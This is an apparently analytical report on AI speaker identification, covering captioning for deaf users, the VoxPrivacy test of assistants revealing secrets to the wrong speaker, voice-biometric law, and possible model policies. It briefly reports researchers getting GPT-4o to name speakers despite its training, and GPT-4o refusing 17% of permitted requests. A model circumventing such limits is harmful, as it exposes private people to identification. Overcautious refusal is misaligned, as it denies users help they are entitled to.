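McDonnell, Liu and colleagues interviewed 15 deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users for *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (2021). All 15 wanted captions to show who was speaking, and seven said their current tools did this inadequately. One man described a lag of about eight seconds, so people who had already finished still seemed to be talking on his screen. When he tried to join in, he sometimes interrupted somebody. The lag also makes it harder to identify the speaker by looking up from the screen, because the person whose words have just appeared may already have stopped talking.

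Video meetings make this easier, because the software can label each caption with the account the sound came from, without analysing anyone's voice. One of the 15 rated Google Meet's speaker labels far above those of other platforms. Five suggested putting each person's captions beside their video, which would remove the need for labels.

In a room, captioning software can also tell speakers apart by the direction of the sound. Dementyev and colleagues built a phone case with four microphones. A voice from the left reaches the left-hand microphones a fraction of a millisecond before the others, and the software converts these delays into an angle. It then colours each caption by direction or puts an arrow beside it. At normal conversational volume, the angle was wrong by 11 to 22 degrees on average, which is accurate enough to tell apart people spaced around a table.

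Eight deaf or hard-of-hearing people tried the system while two researchers chatted across a small table. All eight agreed that showing direction was valuable and liked the coloured text. They worked for the same institution as the researchers, and the study measured their opinions, not how much of the conversation they understood. Still, the study is good evidence that people who rely on captions can benefit from speaker labels without names.

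Telling speakers apart by direction also has practical advantages over voice matching. It works in any language and stores nothing about anyone's voice. Dementyev and colleagues argue that asking every conversation partner for a voice sample would be impractical and would draw attention to a disability that many people prefer to keep discreet. However, the colours stop making sense if people change seats, and they are little use to someone who reads the transcript a week later.

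### When captions need names

A reader who wants to reply to a stranger, or to find out later who promised what, needs names. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VocalEyes*, built a captioning system for an augmented-reality headset that learns names from people's introductions. It works like this:

1. The system splits the speech into utterances and computes a speaker embedding for each one.
2. It compares the embedding with the voice profiles it has already named. If one is similar enough, the caption shows that person's name.
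3. If none is, the caption says "Unknown Speaker", and the system groups the utterance with earlier ones that sound alike.
4. A language model reads the transcript of each unnamed group, looking for an introduction such as "my name is Lily Chen".
5. When it finds one, the system turns the group into a named profile, relabels the person's earlier utterances and uses the name from then on.

Ordinary enrolled labelling replaces the last three steps with a voice sample collected from each person before the meeting. In both versions a person supplies the name, and the software only applies it to other utterances in the same voice.

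The researchers tested the system on 20 people with typical hearing, who took part in scripted meetings with three trained actors. At random moments, they had to name the person speaking. Each participant tried five displays:

| Display | Speakers named correctly |
|---|---|
| Captions only | 47.2% |
| Captions and a marker above the speaker's face | 62.0% |
| Captions with names, and a card showing the speaker's name, role and organisation | 71.5% |
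| Captions with names, and the marker | 82.0% |
| All of these | 87.3% |

Names and location both helped, and helped most together. The difference between the last two rows may be chance. The test favoured displays with names, because participants had to give a name. Nobody has shown that deaf readers would gain as much, though they might gain more, since the participants could also hear the voices.

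The system identified the speaker correctly 88% of the time, in a quiet room where the actors stayed seated. At that rate, a meeting with 200 turns would contain about 24 mistakes. A wrong name credits words to someone who didn't say them, and a deaf reader can't hear the mistake, so "Unknown Speaker" is often the better caption. Livelier conversations would be harder. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), a contest that tested audio models on recordings from smart glasses, found that heavily overlapping speech and long conversations between several people remained difficult.

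VocalEyes also shows a problem with OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o. The model may name a man who says "this is John speaking". Unless he introduces himself again, only his voice connects his later remarks with his name, so a model that never attached names to voices couldn't label those remarks.

### People who cannot recognise voices, and people who cannot see

Someone with phonagnosia, the inability to recognise voices, can understand every word of a phone call without knowing that the caller is her sister. To tell her who is speaking, a model would have to identify the voice from a short list of enrolled people she knows, or answer "unknown" if none matches. The caller's number will often tell her, so a voice label would help mainly with withheld numbers, shared phones, and speakers she can't see because they are in the dark or in another room.

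A person with dementia may want the same help, but a wrong label could do more harm because he may be less able to notice it. Scammers can clone a relative's voice and phone to ask for money, and a device that compares voices could make the scam more convincing by announcing "this is your grandson." Microsoft's *Use cases for Speaker Recognition* warned that the company's voice-matching service was not designed to tell a synthetic or recorded voice from a live one. A voice label should therefore never be the only check before a person with dementia sends money. The caption studies included nobody known to have either condition, so the case for voice labels here rests on reasoning and needs testing with the people concerned.

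Blind people can usually recognise familiar voices themselves. They have more trouble finding out who is in the room but silent, which voice analysis cannot reveal. *A Multimodal Assistive System for Helping Visually Impaired in Social Interactions* (2017) describes a device whose designers based its functions on interviews. It used a camera to tell users who was in the room and when somebody was looking at them.

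Accessibility tools can sometimes help without naming people. *Conversations for Vision* (2018) is a study of sighted assistants who help blind people remotely by video. When a blind presenter asked her audience a question, one assistant would tell her that a man on the left in a red shirt had his hand up, and she would call on "you sir in the red". Another assistant said she kept such descriptions as brief as possible. A sighted presenter in a room of strangers would also have to rely on people's appearance and position.

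### What labelling services offer now

The tenant who wants names in the minutes could use the OpenAI transcription model that accepts up to four reference clips, enough for her four neighbours. OpenAI's *Speaker aware meeting intelligence*, a worked example for developers, uses the model to turn a recorded meeting into a summary and lists of decisions and tasks. The clips are optional, but without them the person who agreed to phone the plumber might appear in the minutes only as "speaker B".

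Clips also keep the labels consistent. Files larger than 25 megabytes have to be split, and the model labels each part separately. A developer on OpenAI's forum found that the person labeled A in one part could become B in the next (*Best Practices for Maintaining Speaker Identity Across Chunks with gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize*).

The service is of little use for live captions because it handles only finished recordings, and OpenAI does not offer speaker labels in its live transcription. In its guide, OpenAI recommends a newer model for ordinary transcription but doesn't say what will replace the speaker labels when the older model shuts down.

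Microsoft offered a similar service, Speaker Recognition, from 2021. Adeogba (2021), in *Announcing General Availability of Speaker Recognition*, described it as a way to verify speakers and personalise products for them. According to Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*, the company required customers to register and allowed only certain uses, to protect people's rights. Microsoft later stopped accepting new registrations.

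Microsoft appears to have closed its Speaker Recognition service after restricting access to it. In *Azure Real-Time diarization* (Khinevich, 2025), a developer asked on Microsoft's support forum how to replace labels such as "Guest-1" with names. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft had announced the retirement of Speaker Recognition on 30 September 2025. Microsoft restricted access out of concern for people's rights, but it may not have withdrawn the service for the same reason.

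The moderator also suggested a workaround: the software separates the speakers, and each person claims a name the first time they speak. Another option is to give each person a separate microphone and label the microphones in advance. Either would give the tenant her minutes without storing a sample of anyone's voice, although the first still uses voices to tell the speakers apart.

Amazon's Voice ID checked whether a caller to a company was the customer they claimed to be. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) announced that Amazon would stop supporting it on 20 May 2026 and gave no reason beyond "careful consideration". Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) quotes an outside consultant's opinion that a lack of expertise and investment was to blame. Amazon recommended that companies using Voice ID switch to Pindrop, another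 voice-authentication company, or send callers a one-time code by text message, so the announcement doesn't seem to be a rejection of voice matching.

The withdrawals therefore don't show that either company concluded speaker recognition is too dangerous to sell. But they leave people with legitimate uses fewer options, and some of those people will probably try a general-purpose model instead.

### One assistant, several people

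If one person asks a kitchen voice assistant to set a timer for the pasta and another asks it to set one for the laundry, the assistant has to tell them apart to answer "how much time is left on my timer?" Telling them apart matters more when one of them has told the assistant a secret that it shouldn't reveal to the other.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxPrivacy*, tested this with 7,107 spoken items, nearly 33 hours of audio, divided equally between English and Chinese. In each dialogue, somebody tells the assistant something private, such as a worry about medical results. Later, either the same person or somebody else asks about it. The test has three levels:

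- **Level 1.** The speaker tells the assistant not to share the secret with anyone, and it should refuse whoever asks.
- **Level 2.** The speaker says something like "let's keep this between us", and the assistant should tell only that person.
- **Level 3.** The speaker gives no instruction. The assistant has to work out that the information is private, and again tell only the person it came from.

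Language models wrote the secrets, and a speech synthesiser read them in voices modelled on 200 speakers for each language. Five people rated a sample of 200 secrets for sensitivity, and gave 92% of them at least 4 out of 5. DeepSeek and Gemini models, which had also helped to write the secrets, judged whether each answer revealed the secret. Human judges who checked a sample of level 1 answers reached similar figures.

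These are the shares of correct decisions in English. At levels 2 and 3, a model that guessed would score about 50%:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with correct speaker labels | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 66% | 55% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41% | 48% | 50% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 27% | 50% | 48% |
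| Kimi-Audio after extra training | 88% | 84% | 78% |

The downloadable models did no better than chance at deciding who should hear a secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but it still told the secret to the wrong person about 23% of the time at level 2 and about 31% of the time at level 3. The researchers then trained Kimi-Audio on more than 4,000 hours of similar dialogues and general speech tasks. It then outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro but still gave away about a fifth of the secrets at level 2.

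Synthetic voices might be easier or harder to tell apart than real ones, so the researchers had 18 volunteers record 586 of the items. The results were much the same. The downloadable models scored near 50% at levels 2 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 71% and 75% in English. Similar voices made the task harder, and the retrained model's score fell from 84% to 78% at level 2 when the person asking sounded like the owner of the secret.

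Gemini 2.0 Flash's results suggest that the main obstacle is voice processing, although the researchers conclude that it is common sense. The model scored 22 percentage points lower at level 2 and 30 points lower at level 3 when it heard the audio than when it read text with correct speaker labels. With the labels, its score fell only 3 points when it had to judge for itself what was private. Mistakes in understanding the words may explain some of the gap between text and audio, but the model could evidently handle secrets appropriately when the labels identified who was asking.

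This suggests a cheaper fix than retraining. A separate program could compare the new voice with the one that disclosed the secret, and pass "same speaker" or "different speaker" to the language model as text. The researchers object that outside checks either require everyone to register in advance or separate each person's history from everyone else's. But the program could take its sample from the conversation in which the person told the secret, as VocalEyes does with introductions, and it would never need to know anyone's name. It would still make errors, so nobody should trust a shared assistant with a secret that could put them in danger at home.

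### Attributing a recording to a public figure

Journalists, historians and courts sometimes need to know whether the voice on a recording belongs to a particular well-known person. They usually start with a name and want to know how strongly the voice supports it, so their task is verification.

A Spanish case seems to be an example of a legitimate use, although the account comes from a news aggregator and needs confirmation. In May 2018 the Basque armed group ETA announced its dissolution in a recorded statement. According to Particle.news' *Audiencia Nacional Processes Josu Ternera as Leader of ETA*, the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force, attributed the voice to José Antonio Urruticoechea, known as Josu Ternera. Judge Santiago Pedraz relied on the police report when he changed the accusation from membership of ETA to leadership. He also had an internal document, found at Urruticoechea's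 French refuge, that ETA normally restricted to its executive committee.

According to the summary, the report "confirmed" the voice, but the summary gives no likelihood ratio, comparison population or error rate. If the report was no more specific, it has the same fault as the verdicts that misled earlier courts. The seized document is useful because it doesn't depend on how anybody sounds.

A journalist with a leaked recording of a minister is in a similar position. She already suspects he is the speaker, and needs to know how often another man with the same accent, or an impressionist, would sound as similar on a recording this poor. A validated system can answer at least the part about other men, provided somebody has tested it on recordings like hers. It gives a calibrated likelihood ratio, and the same version remains available long enough for another expert to repeat the comparison.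 A chatbot might well recognise the minister, since GPT-4o named Donald Trump correctly every time it gave an answer. But it would give her only a name or a "yes", and her question could bias that answer by revealing whom she suspects.

Neither tool can rule out a clone of the minister's voice, so she also needs to find out where the recording came from.

Historians sometimes have a harder question because they have no name to start from. A radio archive might hold a panel discussion from the 1950s with no list of the guests. If the presenter introduces them, the transcript is enough. If not, the archive could use open-set identification, comparing each voice with labelled broadcasts from the same period and treating the closest match as a lead to check against diaries and programme schedules. A general-purpose model could also suggest a name, which would do little harm if the historian treated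 it as a guess, but the guess might end up in the catalogue as a fact.

### How many uses need a stranger's name

A use needs open-set naming of strangers only if the software must name somebody from the voice alone, when nobody has supplied a sample or a suspected name. The table applies that test to each use:

| Use | What the user needs to know | Must software compare voices? | Must it name strangers? |
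|---|---|---|---|
| Live captions in a group | When the speaker changes, and where the speaker is | No, direction can be enough | No |
| Minutes and transcripts | Which participant said what | No, if people have their own microphones | No |
| Phonagnosia or dementia | Which familiar person this is, or that it is none of them | Yes | No |
| Blind people in meetings | Who is present, and where | No | No |
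| Shared assistant | Whether this is the person who spoke before | Yes | No |
| Recording of a suspected public figure | How strongly the voice supports the suspicion | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled archive recording | Which public figure this might be | Yes, if no one says the names | No, but it is open-set |

None of the seven uses requires a model to name a private stranger. The archive comes closest, and the people it might identify had their voices broadcast under their own names. But four of the seven depend on comparing voices, so a model that refused every comparison would fail those users.

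## What privacy law says about voices

Four of the seven legitimate uses depend on comparing voices, so a company that offers them needs to know when a recording becomes biometric data, which the law restricts. In Illinois, this depends mainly on what the company could do with the recording, while under EU data protection law it depends on the company's purpose.

### The Illinois act

Most American lawsuits about voiceprints arise under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, or BIPA (Illinois General Assembly, 2008). Its definitions, in *740 ILCS 14/10*, list "voiceprint" alongside fingerprints, retina scans and scans of face geometry, and exclude photographs and physical descriptions such as height. They don't define "voiceprint", so judges have had to work out what it means.

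Under the act, before collecting a person's voiceprint, a company must tell her in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must also get her written release and publish a policy for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data. The act covers individuals as well as companies, but not state and local agencies or contractors working for them, so it offers little protection to people whose calls a state prison monitors.

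Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method.

Lawyers still disagree about how to count damages under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed for seven journalists and audiobook narrators, interprets an April 2026 appeal ruling as allowing separate damages for each part of the act that a company breaks. The suit relies on five parts, so each person could receive $5,000 for negligence or $25,000 for recklessness. Even with a single award per person, the total can be very large. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Illinois State Court Grants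 Certification Of BIPA Class*, report that Apple had between 2.6 and 3.9 million Siri users in Illinois during the period covered by one case. At $1,000 each, damages would be $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion.

### Delgado v. Meta

In 2023 Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, sued Meta. She had dictated messages, sent voice messages and made calls on Messenger, and she alleged that Meta had taken her voiceprint without her consent. Meta replied that it had only recordings and that she did not claim it had ever used them to identify her.

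Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence at the first stage. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she followed Illinois rulings that define a voiceprint as data unique to a person that "could be used to identify someone". Delgado had pointed to a Meta patent for recognising users by voice. In one of its examples, a device at Marsha's house hears her guest Jan, identifies Jan from her voice and her connection to Marsha, and chooses advertisements for both of them. A patent doesn't prove that Meta uses the method, but at that stage the judge had to accept Delgado's allegations as true.

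A few months later, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Illston's court, decided a similar case about faces, *Zellmer v. Meta*. Meta had computed "face signatures" from photos of a man that his friends had uploaded. The court ruled that the act did not apply, because he was not a Facebook user and the signatures could not identify him. But it also endorsed the view that the act applies to a company that could identify people from their data, even if it never does.

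That made Meta's capabilities the main issue. In January 2025, Judge Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on what evidence Meta had to disclose. The ruling, *Order Re*, did not let the company limit its answers to technology it had "set up" to run on Illinois users' recordings.

In May 2026 Illston refused to decide Delgado's case in Meta's favour without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's summary, quotes her test as "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate who a user is. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. According to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on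 voice recordings* (2026), she found that the facts about Meta's capabilities were in dispute. She did not find that Meta had broken the law.

Meta asked to appeal at once, questioning whether a recording counts as a voiceprint just because its holder could convert it into different data that would identify the speaker when combined with other data (MLex, *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). Illston refused in July, saying that *Zellmer* had already settled the test (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). In August Delgado asked her to let the case proceed on behalf of Illinois residents who had posted videos containing their voices on Facebook or sent unencrypted voice or video messages on Messenger.

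Meta's objection is serious. Free software can turn almost any recording into a speaker embedding, so a loose capability test would cover nearly every company that stores voices. Perkins Coie, another law firm, lists questions that *Zellmer* left open, such as whether a company "could" identify people if doing so would take significant engineering, and whether identifying someone requires a name.

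If "could" includes what a developer could do after a little extra training, an audio model that compares voices badly today is already covered. Whether a model is covered also depends on the number of candidates, since a system that can identify someone on a short list may fail to find them in a large archive.

Protection is weaker in most other states. Only Texas, Illinois and Washington have standalone biometric laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). California's privacy act covers recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, but according to He and colleagues, individuals can sue under it only after a security breach. In September 2026 a Californian lost a lawsuit against Meta over his voiceprint. He had sued under an anti-hacking law, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*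 (2026). The judge found that he had authorised the use of his data, Kimery reports in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026).

### The GDPR and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for using it and must tell the person how it will be used. Software produces biometric data when it processes the recording in a way that allows or confirms "unique identification". Article 9 bans processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone unless an exception applies, and the most relevant exception is explicit consent. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the people affected can claim compensation.

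The purpose of the processing is therefore crucial. A call centre that stores recordings to settle complaints does not fall under Article 9 just because it could run voice matching on them, although that might be enough under the Illinois test.

The EU's AI Act regulates products and their uses. It defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Its introductory text lists voice among the features that such systems may use, so the rules are not limited to faces. But each rule has its own scope and its own start date:

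| Rule | Does it cover voices? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Police may not use real-time remote identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for abduction victims | Yes | In force since February 2025 |
| Nobody may build face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping | No | In force since February 2025 |
| Nobody may use AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes | In force since February 2025 |
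| Makers and users of other remote identification systems must meet "high-risk" duties, such as testing accuracy and keeping records | Yes | Originally due in August 2026, with a planned delay to December 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the European Parliament and the member states then both supported December 2027 as the new date. If that date holds, these rules, which are the most relevant to searching recorded voices, do not apply yet. Neither does their requirement that police get authorisation for many searches of recordings. The ban on real-time identification does not make up for the delay, because it covers physical places and not phone calls or podcasts.

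### Naming a stranger

Suppose the tenant uploads a clip of a man she doesn't know and asks a chatbot for his name.

In Illinois, the chatbot company's risk depends on whether its system could identify the man. If he is a private person whose voice was not in the training data under his name, the model can't identify him, and *Zellmer* suggests that the act does not apply. A broadcaster whose voice the model can recognize has a better claim, which is odd because the private man probably has more reason to expect anonymity. The private man's claim is stronger if the tenant also uploads a labelled clip of him, since the model could then identify him by comparing the recordings. Even then, a judge would have to decide whether answering "same speaker" counts as identifying someone.

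Training the model to refuse would not necessarily protect the company. A model that recognises the broadcaster but declines to name him is still able to do so, and He et al. got GPT-4o to answer despite its training.

The company probably can't rely on its terms of service either. Illston applied Illinois law to Delgado although Meta's terms specified California law. Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026) reports that another judge has allowed Meta to ask a different appeal court whether Illinois judges must consider the state's public policy before enforcing such terms. If Meta wins, its users could lose their Illinois claims. The man in the tenant's recording never agreed to any terms, so he should be in a stronger position than the user.

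A company that names a public figure from his voice without his consent would probably be liable under the GDPR, because Article 9 restricts this kind of processing. The company might argue that he has made his own voice public, but publishing an interview is not the same as publishing a template for recognising the speaker. Several European regulators fined Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photographs that people had put online.

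The tenant is probably exempt, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. The manager with the anonymous complaint is not exempt. He decides why to process the voices, so his company is responsible for the comparison, and the chatbot company may be only its contractor. In Illinois, the tenant could in theory be liable because the act covers individuals, but a claim against her looks weak because she receives a name, not a voiceprint.

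The AI Act adds little here. It does not regulate private, non-professional users, and the chatbot's maker can say that it did not intend the product for identification. It is also debatable whether a model's learned parameters count as a "reference database". A firm that turned the chatbot into a voice-search service would find it harder to avoid the Act, because a business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of its maker.

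### Labelling family members

An app that labels the voices of enrolled relatives, for example for a woman with phonagnosia, is much easier to run lawfully because each relative can consent. Illinois requires a written release, which a parent signs for a child. Amazon's Alexa has a similar feature, Voice ID, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) describes a certified class of about 1.2 million Illinois users who allege that Amazon violated the state's biometric privacy act. The case shows that a company can face a claim that it failed to get proper consent even when users set up voice profiles.

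Guests are harder to handle, because the app has to analyse their voices to answer "unknown", and they have signed nothing. A system such as VocalEyes, which learns names from introductions, has the same problem. A person who says "my name is Lily Chen" has not given written or explicit consent to voice matching.

Illinois law may cover diarization, although it names nobody, if it uses embeddings that could identify people. Richards (2026) reports in *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* that a lawsuit alleges Zoom's AI Companion collects meeting participants' voiceprints. If such claims succeed, a deaf person's captioning app could need signed consent from everyone at the dinner table. An app that told speakers apart by the direction of the sound would avoid this.

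Keeping the voice data on the user's own phone also helps. In 2022 an Illinois appeal court ruled that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprints and face scans that people stored on their own devices to unlock them. The same reasoning could protect the maker of a labelling app that never receives the profiles. In the EU, a relative who runs the app at home could rely on the household exemption. The AI Act's remote identification rules probably don't cover relatives who enrolled themselves, because those relatives take an active part.

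If the app does send profiles to a server, the company that runs it is the likely defendant, but several companies may be involved. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, customers who had called a financial company sued Amazon, whose call-centre service had routed the calls. They alleged that Pindrop's technology had voiceprinted them, and they lost. People who bring such claims therefore can't assume that the company carrying the calls will have to pay.

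### Voices inside a model

A model may also encode voices without naming anyone. The journalists and narrators suing Meta allege that it trained speech models on their recordings and that their voiceprints are now part of the models' parameters. They want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the recordings. In August 2026, Apple, Meta and seven other companies faced lawsuits over voice recordings used for training, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

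These claims have yet to succeed, and they are hard to prove. A model trained on a narrator's audiobooks may have learned very little that is specific to her. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta, in a parallel suit about faces, argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their particular photos. The capability test suggests that a court in a voice case should ask whether anyone can get the model to recognise the person. That has been done with GPT-4o and Donald Trump, but nobody has checked for most people in the training data.

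EU data protection law could lead to a different answer. A developer that trains a model to understand speech can argue that Article 9 does not apply because the developer does not aim to identify anyone. Training the model to refuse to identify speakers supports this argument, because it is evidence of the developer's purpose. But the developer still needs a legal basis for using the recordings. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be identifiable from it or to have their data extracted by querying it. A model that names public figures from their voices would be unlikely to meet that standard, at least for those people.

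The EU AI Act mostly doesn't restrict identifying people by their voices. Its ban on indiscriminate scraping covers facial images, so a company could collect voices from podcasts to build a search engine that identifies speakers without breaking that rule, although the GDPR would still apply.

### Does the law need voices to be unique?

Much of this law is based on the idea that voices are unique, which speech scientists reject. Illinois legislators justified their act by finding that biometrics are "biologically unique to the individual", so a person whose data leaks "has no recourse". Yang and colleagues point out that US federal law on identity fraud lists a "voice print" as an example of "unique biometric data".

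A defendant could try to exploit the mistake by arguing that a voiceprint must be unique, that no voice is, and that no company has therefore ever collected one. Judges are unlikely to accept this, because the legislature clearly meant the word to cover something. The capability test is a better reading because data can help to identify a person without being unique to them. An embedding that can pick a whistleblower out of 20 colleagues exposes that person even if thousands of strangers would score as high. The legislators' practical concern also still holds in a weaker form, because although people's voices change with age and illness, nobody can replace a voice as they would a password.

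Treating a voice like a fingerprint does more harm to people whom a system wrongly identifies, because lawmakers who do so will worry about who collects the voice and not about how often the match is wrong. Suppose a chatbot hears a stranger and names Ben. Under the Illinois act, Ben may have no claim, because nobody collected his voice. He has a better claim under the GDPR, because the false statement is personal data about him and companies must take reasonable steps to keep such data accurate. But he would first have to find out that someone had asked the chatbot who was speaking.

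## Refusal compared with narrower rules

The manager with the anonymous complaint and a deaf woman who wants captions at a family dinner may both ask a general-purpose audio model who is speaking. A developer who wants to help her without helping him could choose among five rules:

- Blanket refusal: the model never names anybody from a voice and never says whether two voices match. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o covers the naming part.
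- Enrolled voices only: the model names people who have given a voice sample and agreed to the labelling, and calls everyone else "unknown speaker" or gives them a letter.
- Public figures in public speech: the model may recognise a well-known person's voice in a broadcast, speech or published interview, but nobody else's.
- Calibrated likelihood ratio (LR): the model gives neither a name nor a "yes". Given two clips, it reports an LR and describes the population of other speakers behind it.
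- Vetted users: the general-purpose model refuses everyone, and a separate validated service compares voices for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

All five rules let the model use a name that somebody says aloud and label speakers by number.

### Six requests

The table shows what a model that followed each rule perfectly would do with six requests:

| Request | Blanket refusal | Enrolled voices only | Public figures | Calibrated LR | Vetted users |
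|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an anonymous caller | Refuses | "Unknown speaker" | Refuses | No name, but an LR if the user has a suspect | Approved investigators only |
| Name a politician in a broadcast | Refuses | "Unknown speaker" | Names her | An LR if the user suggests her and has a sample | Approved archives or newsrooms only |
| Infer a name from the words spoken | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |
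| Compare two clips for a legal dispute | Refuses | Refuses unless the known speaker has enrolled | Refuses | An LR, if tests cover such recordings | Approved examiners only |
| Caption a family dinner | Numbers | Names of enrolled relatives | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers |
| Search an archive | Refuses | Finds enrolled people | Finds public figures in broadcasts | An LR for each candidate | Approved users only |

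Several of these cells are hard to implement because every rule lets the model infer a name from the words, and the model must judge whether the words alone are enough. GPT-4o refused 17% of the requests that OpenAI wanted it to answer, and the narrower rules require the same judgment.

The public-figure rule is circular because the model has to recognise a voice before it can tell whether the speaker is famous enough to name. If it mistakes a private caller for a senator, the rule allows it to name the senator. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o on twelve public figures. Its answers were right about 51% of the time on average, and for seven of the twelve they were wrong more often than right. Image models can make similar mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal warned GPT-4 might correctly recognise someone in a photo as a chief executive but give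 the wrong name.

The model also can't determine from the audio whether speech was public. A minister may sound much the same in a radio interview as in a leaked phone call, and a user can claim that any clip came from the radio. A developer could instead match the recording itself against a catalogue of broadcasts, much as music apps recognise songs. A match would show that somebody had published the speech, and the catalogue would often include the speaker's name. This method wouldn't help a historian with an uncatalogued tape.

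The enrolled-only rule is closest to an existing product. According to OpenAI's guide, its transcription model labels segments that match a reference clip with the name the developer supplied, and labels other speakers A, B and so on. The guide doesn't mention proof that the people on the reference clips agreed. The manager could label an employee's voicemail "Ben", submit the complaint and see whether the name came back.

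An app could make people enrol by reading out a sentence it had just generated, so that nobody could enrol them with an old voicemail. A cloned voice might still pass, and a manager could order all his staff to enrol, so the rule also needs to limit which recordings the software will label. The software could label conversations that the enrolled people are taking part in, and notify them whenever somebody checks an uploaded file against their voices.

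Consent doesn't make a voice comparison accurate. David Shawn Pope told the jury that he had made his tape to prove his innocence, but an expert used it against him. Someone accused of making a threatening call might also enrol his own voice to prove his innocence, and he would still need an examiner with a tested system.

Vetting users has a different weakness, because confirming who users are reveals little about the harm they may do. A prison service and a radio archive could request the same kind of search, and the prison service could easily prove its identity. A record of past work isn't a good test either, since French courts kept commissioning LIPSADON for years. The provider should approve each purpose separately, test the system on recordings like the user's, and keep a log that a defence lawyer can obtain. Microsoft's registration scheme suggests that a company can run something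 like this, but the scheme's later closure shows that approved users can lose access.

A likelihood ratio (LR) can mislead in an archive search and is little use in captions. In an archive of 100,000 voices, a candidate with an LR of 1,000 ("strong support" on the verbal scale) has only about a 1% chance of being the speaker. Nobody using captions at dinner could follow the conversation while reading LRs, so the software has to set a threshold and show either a name or "unknown speaker".

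### Why "it sounds like Ben" is not a likelihood ratio

Some developers may prefer a compromise in which the model gives a name but hedges it, as GPT-4o does with accents. A hedged name still does the same harm, because a manager who reads "it sounds like Ben" will suspect Ben.

The phrase also leaves out most of what an LR contains. It describes similarity but not typicality, so it could be equally true of Ben's brother and of many other men with Ben's accent. Its strength also varies. If it replaced GPT-4o's "yes", its LR would be about twice as high on VoxCeleb1's original list as on the hard list, but the user would read the same words. "Moderate support" is vague too, but it stands for a range of LRs.

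A number taken from inside the model needs interpreting as well. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* scores its trained models by comparing the probabilities they assign to "yes" and "no", and calls the logarithm of the result a log-likelihood ratio. But this ratio compares how probable two answers are, given the recordings, so it behaves more like posterior odds than a forensic LR. For a well-trained model, the prior odds come from the mix of training pairs:

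p(yes) / p(no) ≈ LR × (same-speaker pairs / different-speaker pairs)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, which is odds of 9 to 1. Half of the training pairs in this study had the same speaker, so the likelihood ratio (LR) would be about 9. If only one training pair in ten had the same speaker, the same odds would mean an LR of about 81. Either figure would hold only for speakers and recordings like those in the training data.

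To give a proper likelihood ratio, a model would need a score on a fine enough scale, calibration and testing on recordings like the user's, and a fixed question. The last requirement is hard for a chatbot to meet. *Cryfish* (2025), which describes an audio model of that name, reports that rewording the prompt changed the voice-comparison results of every audio language model tested except one. The exception was a version trained only to compare voices, which ignored the prompt completely and so was no longer general-purpose.

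A model can also produce a report that looks forensic without meeting these requirements. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that compares two voices and reports the result in the style of forensic casework, with sections on recording conditions, voice quality and weight of evidence. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.99% on VoxCeleb1's original list, which gives a "same speaker" verdict a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 100. On SITW, a set of recordings unlike its training data, the EER was 3.39% and the LR about 28.

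Each report ends with a sentence about statistical strength, but the researchers did not evaluate that sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the training reports from prompts that included the correct answer, so a model trained on them may learn to justify any verdict.

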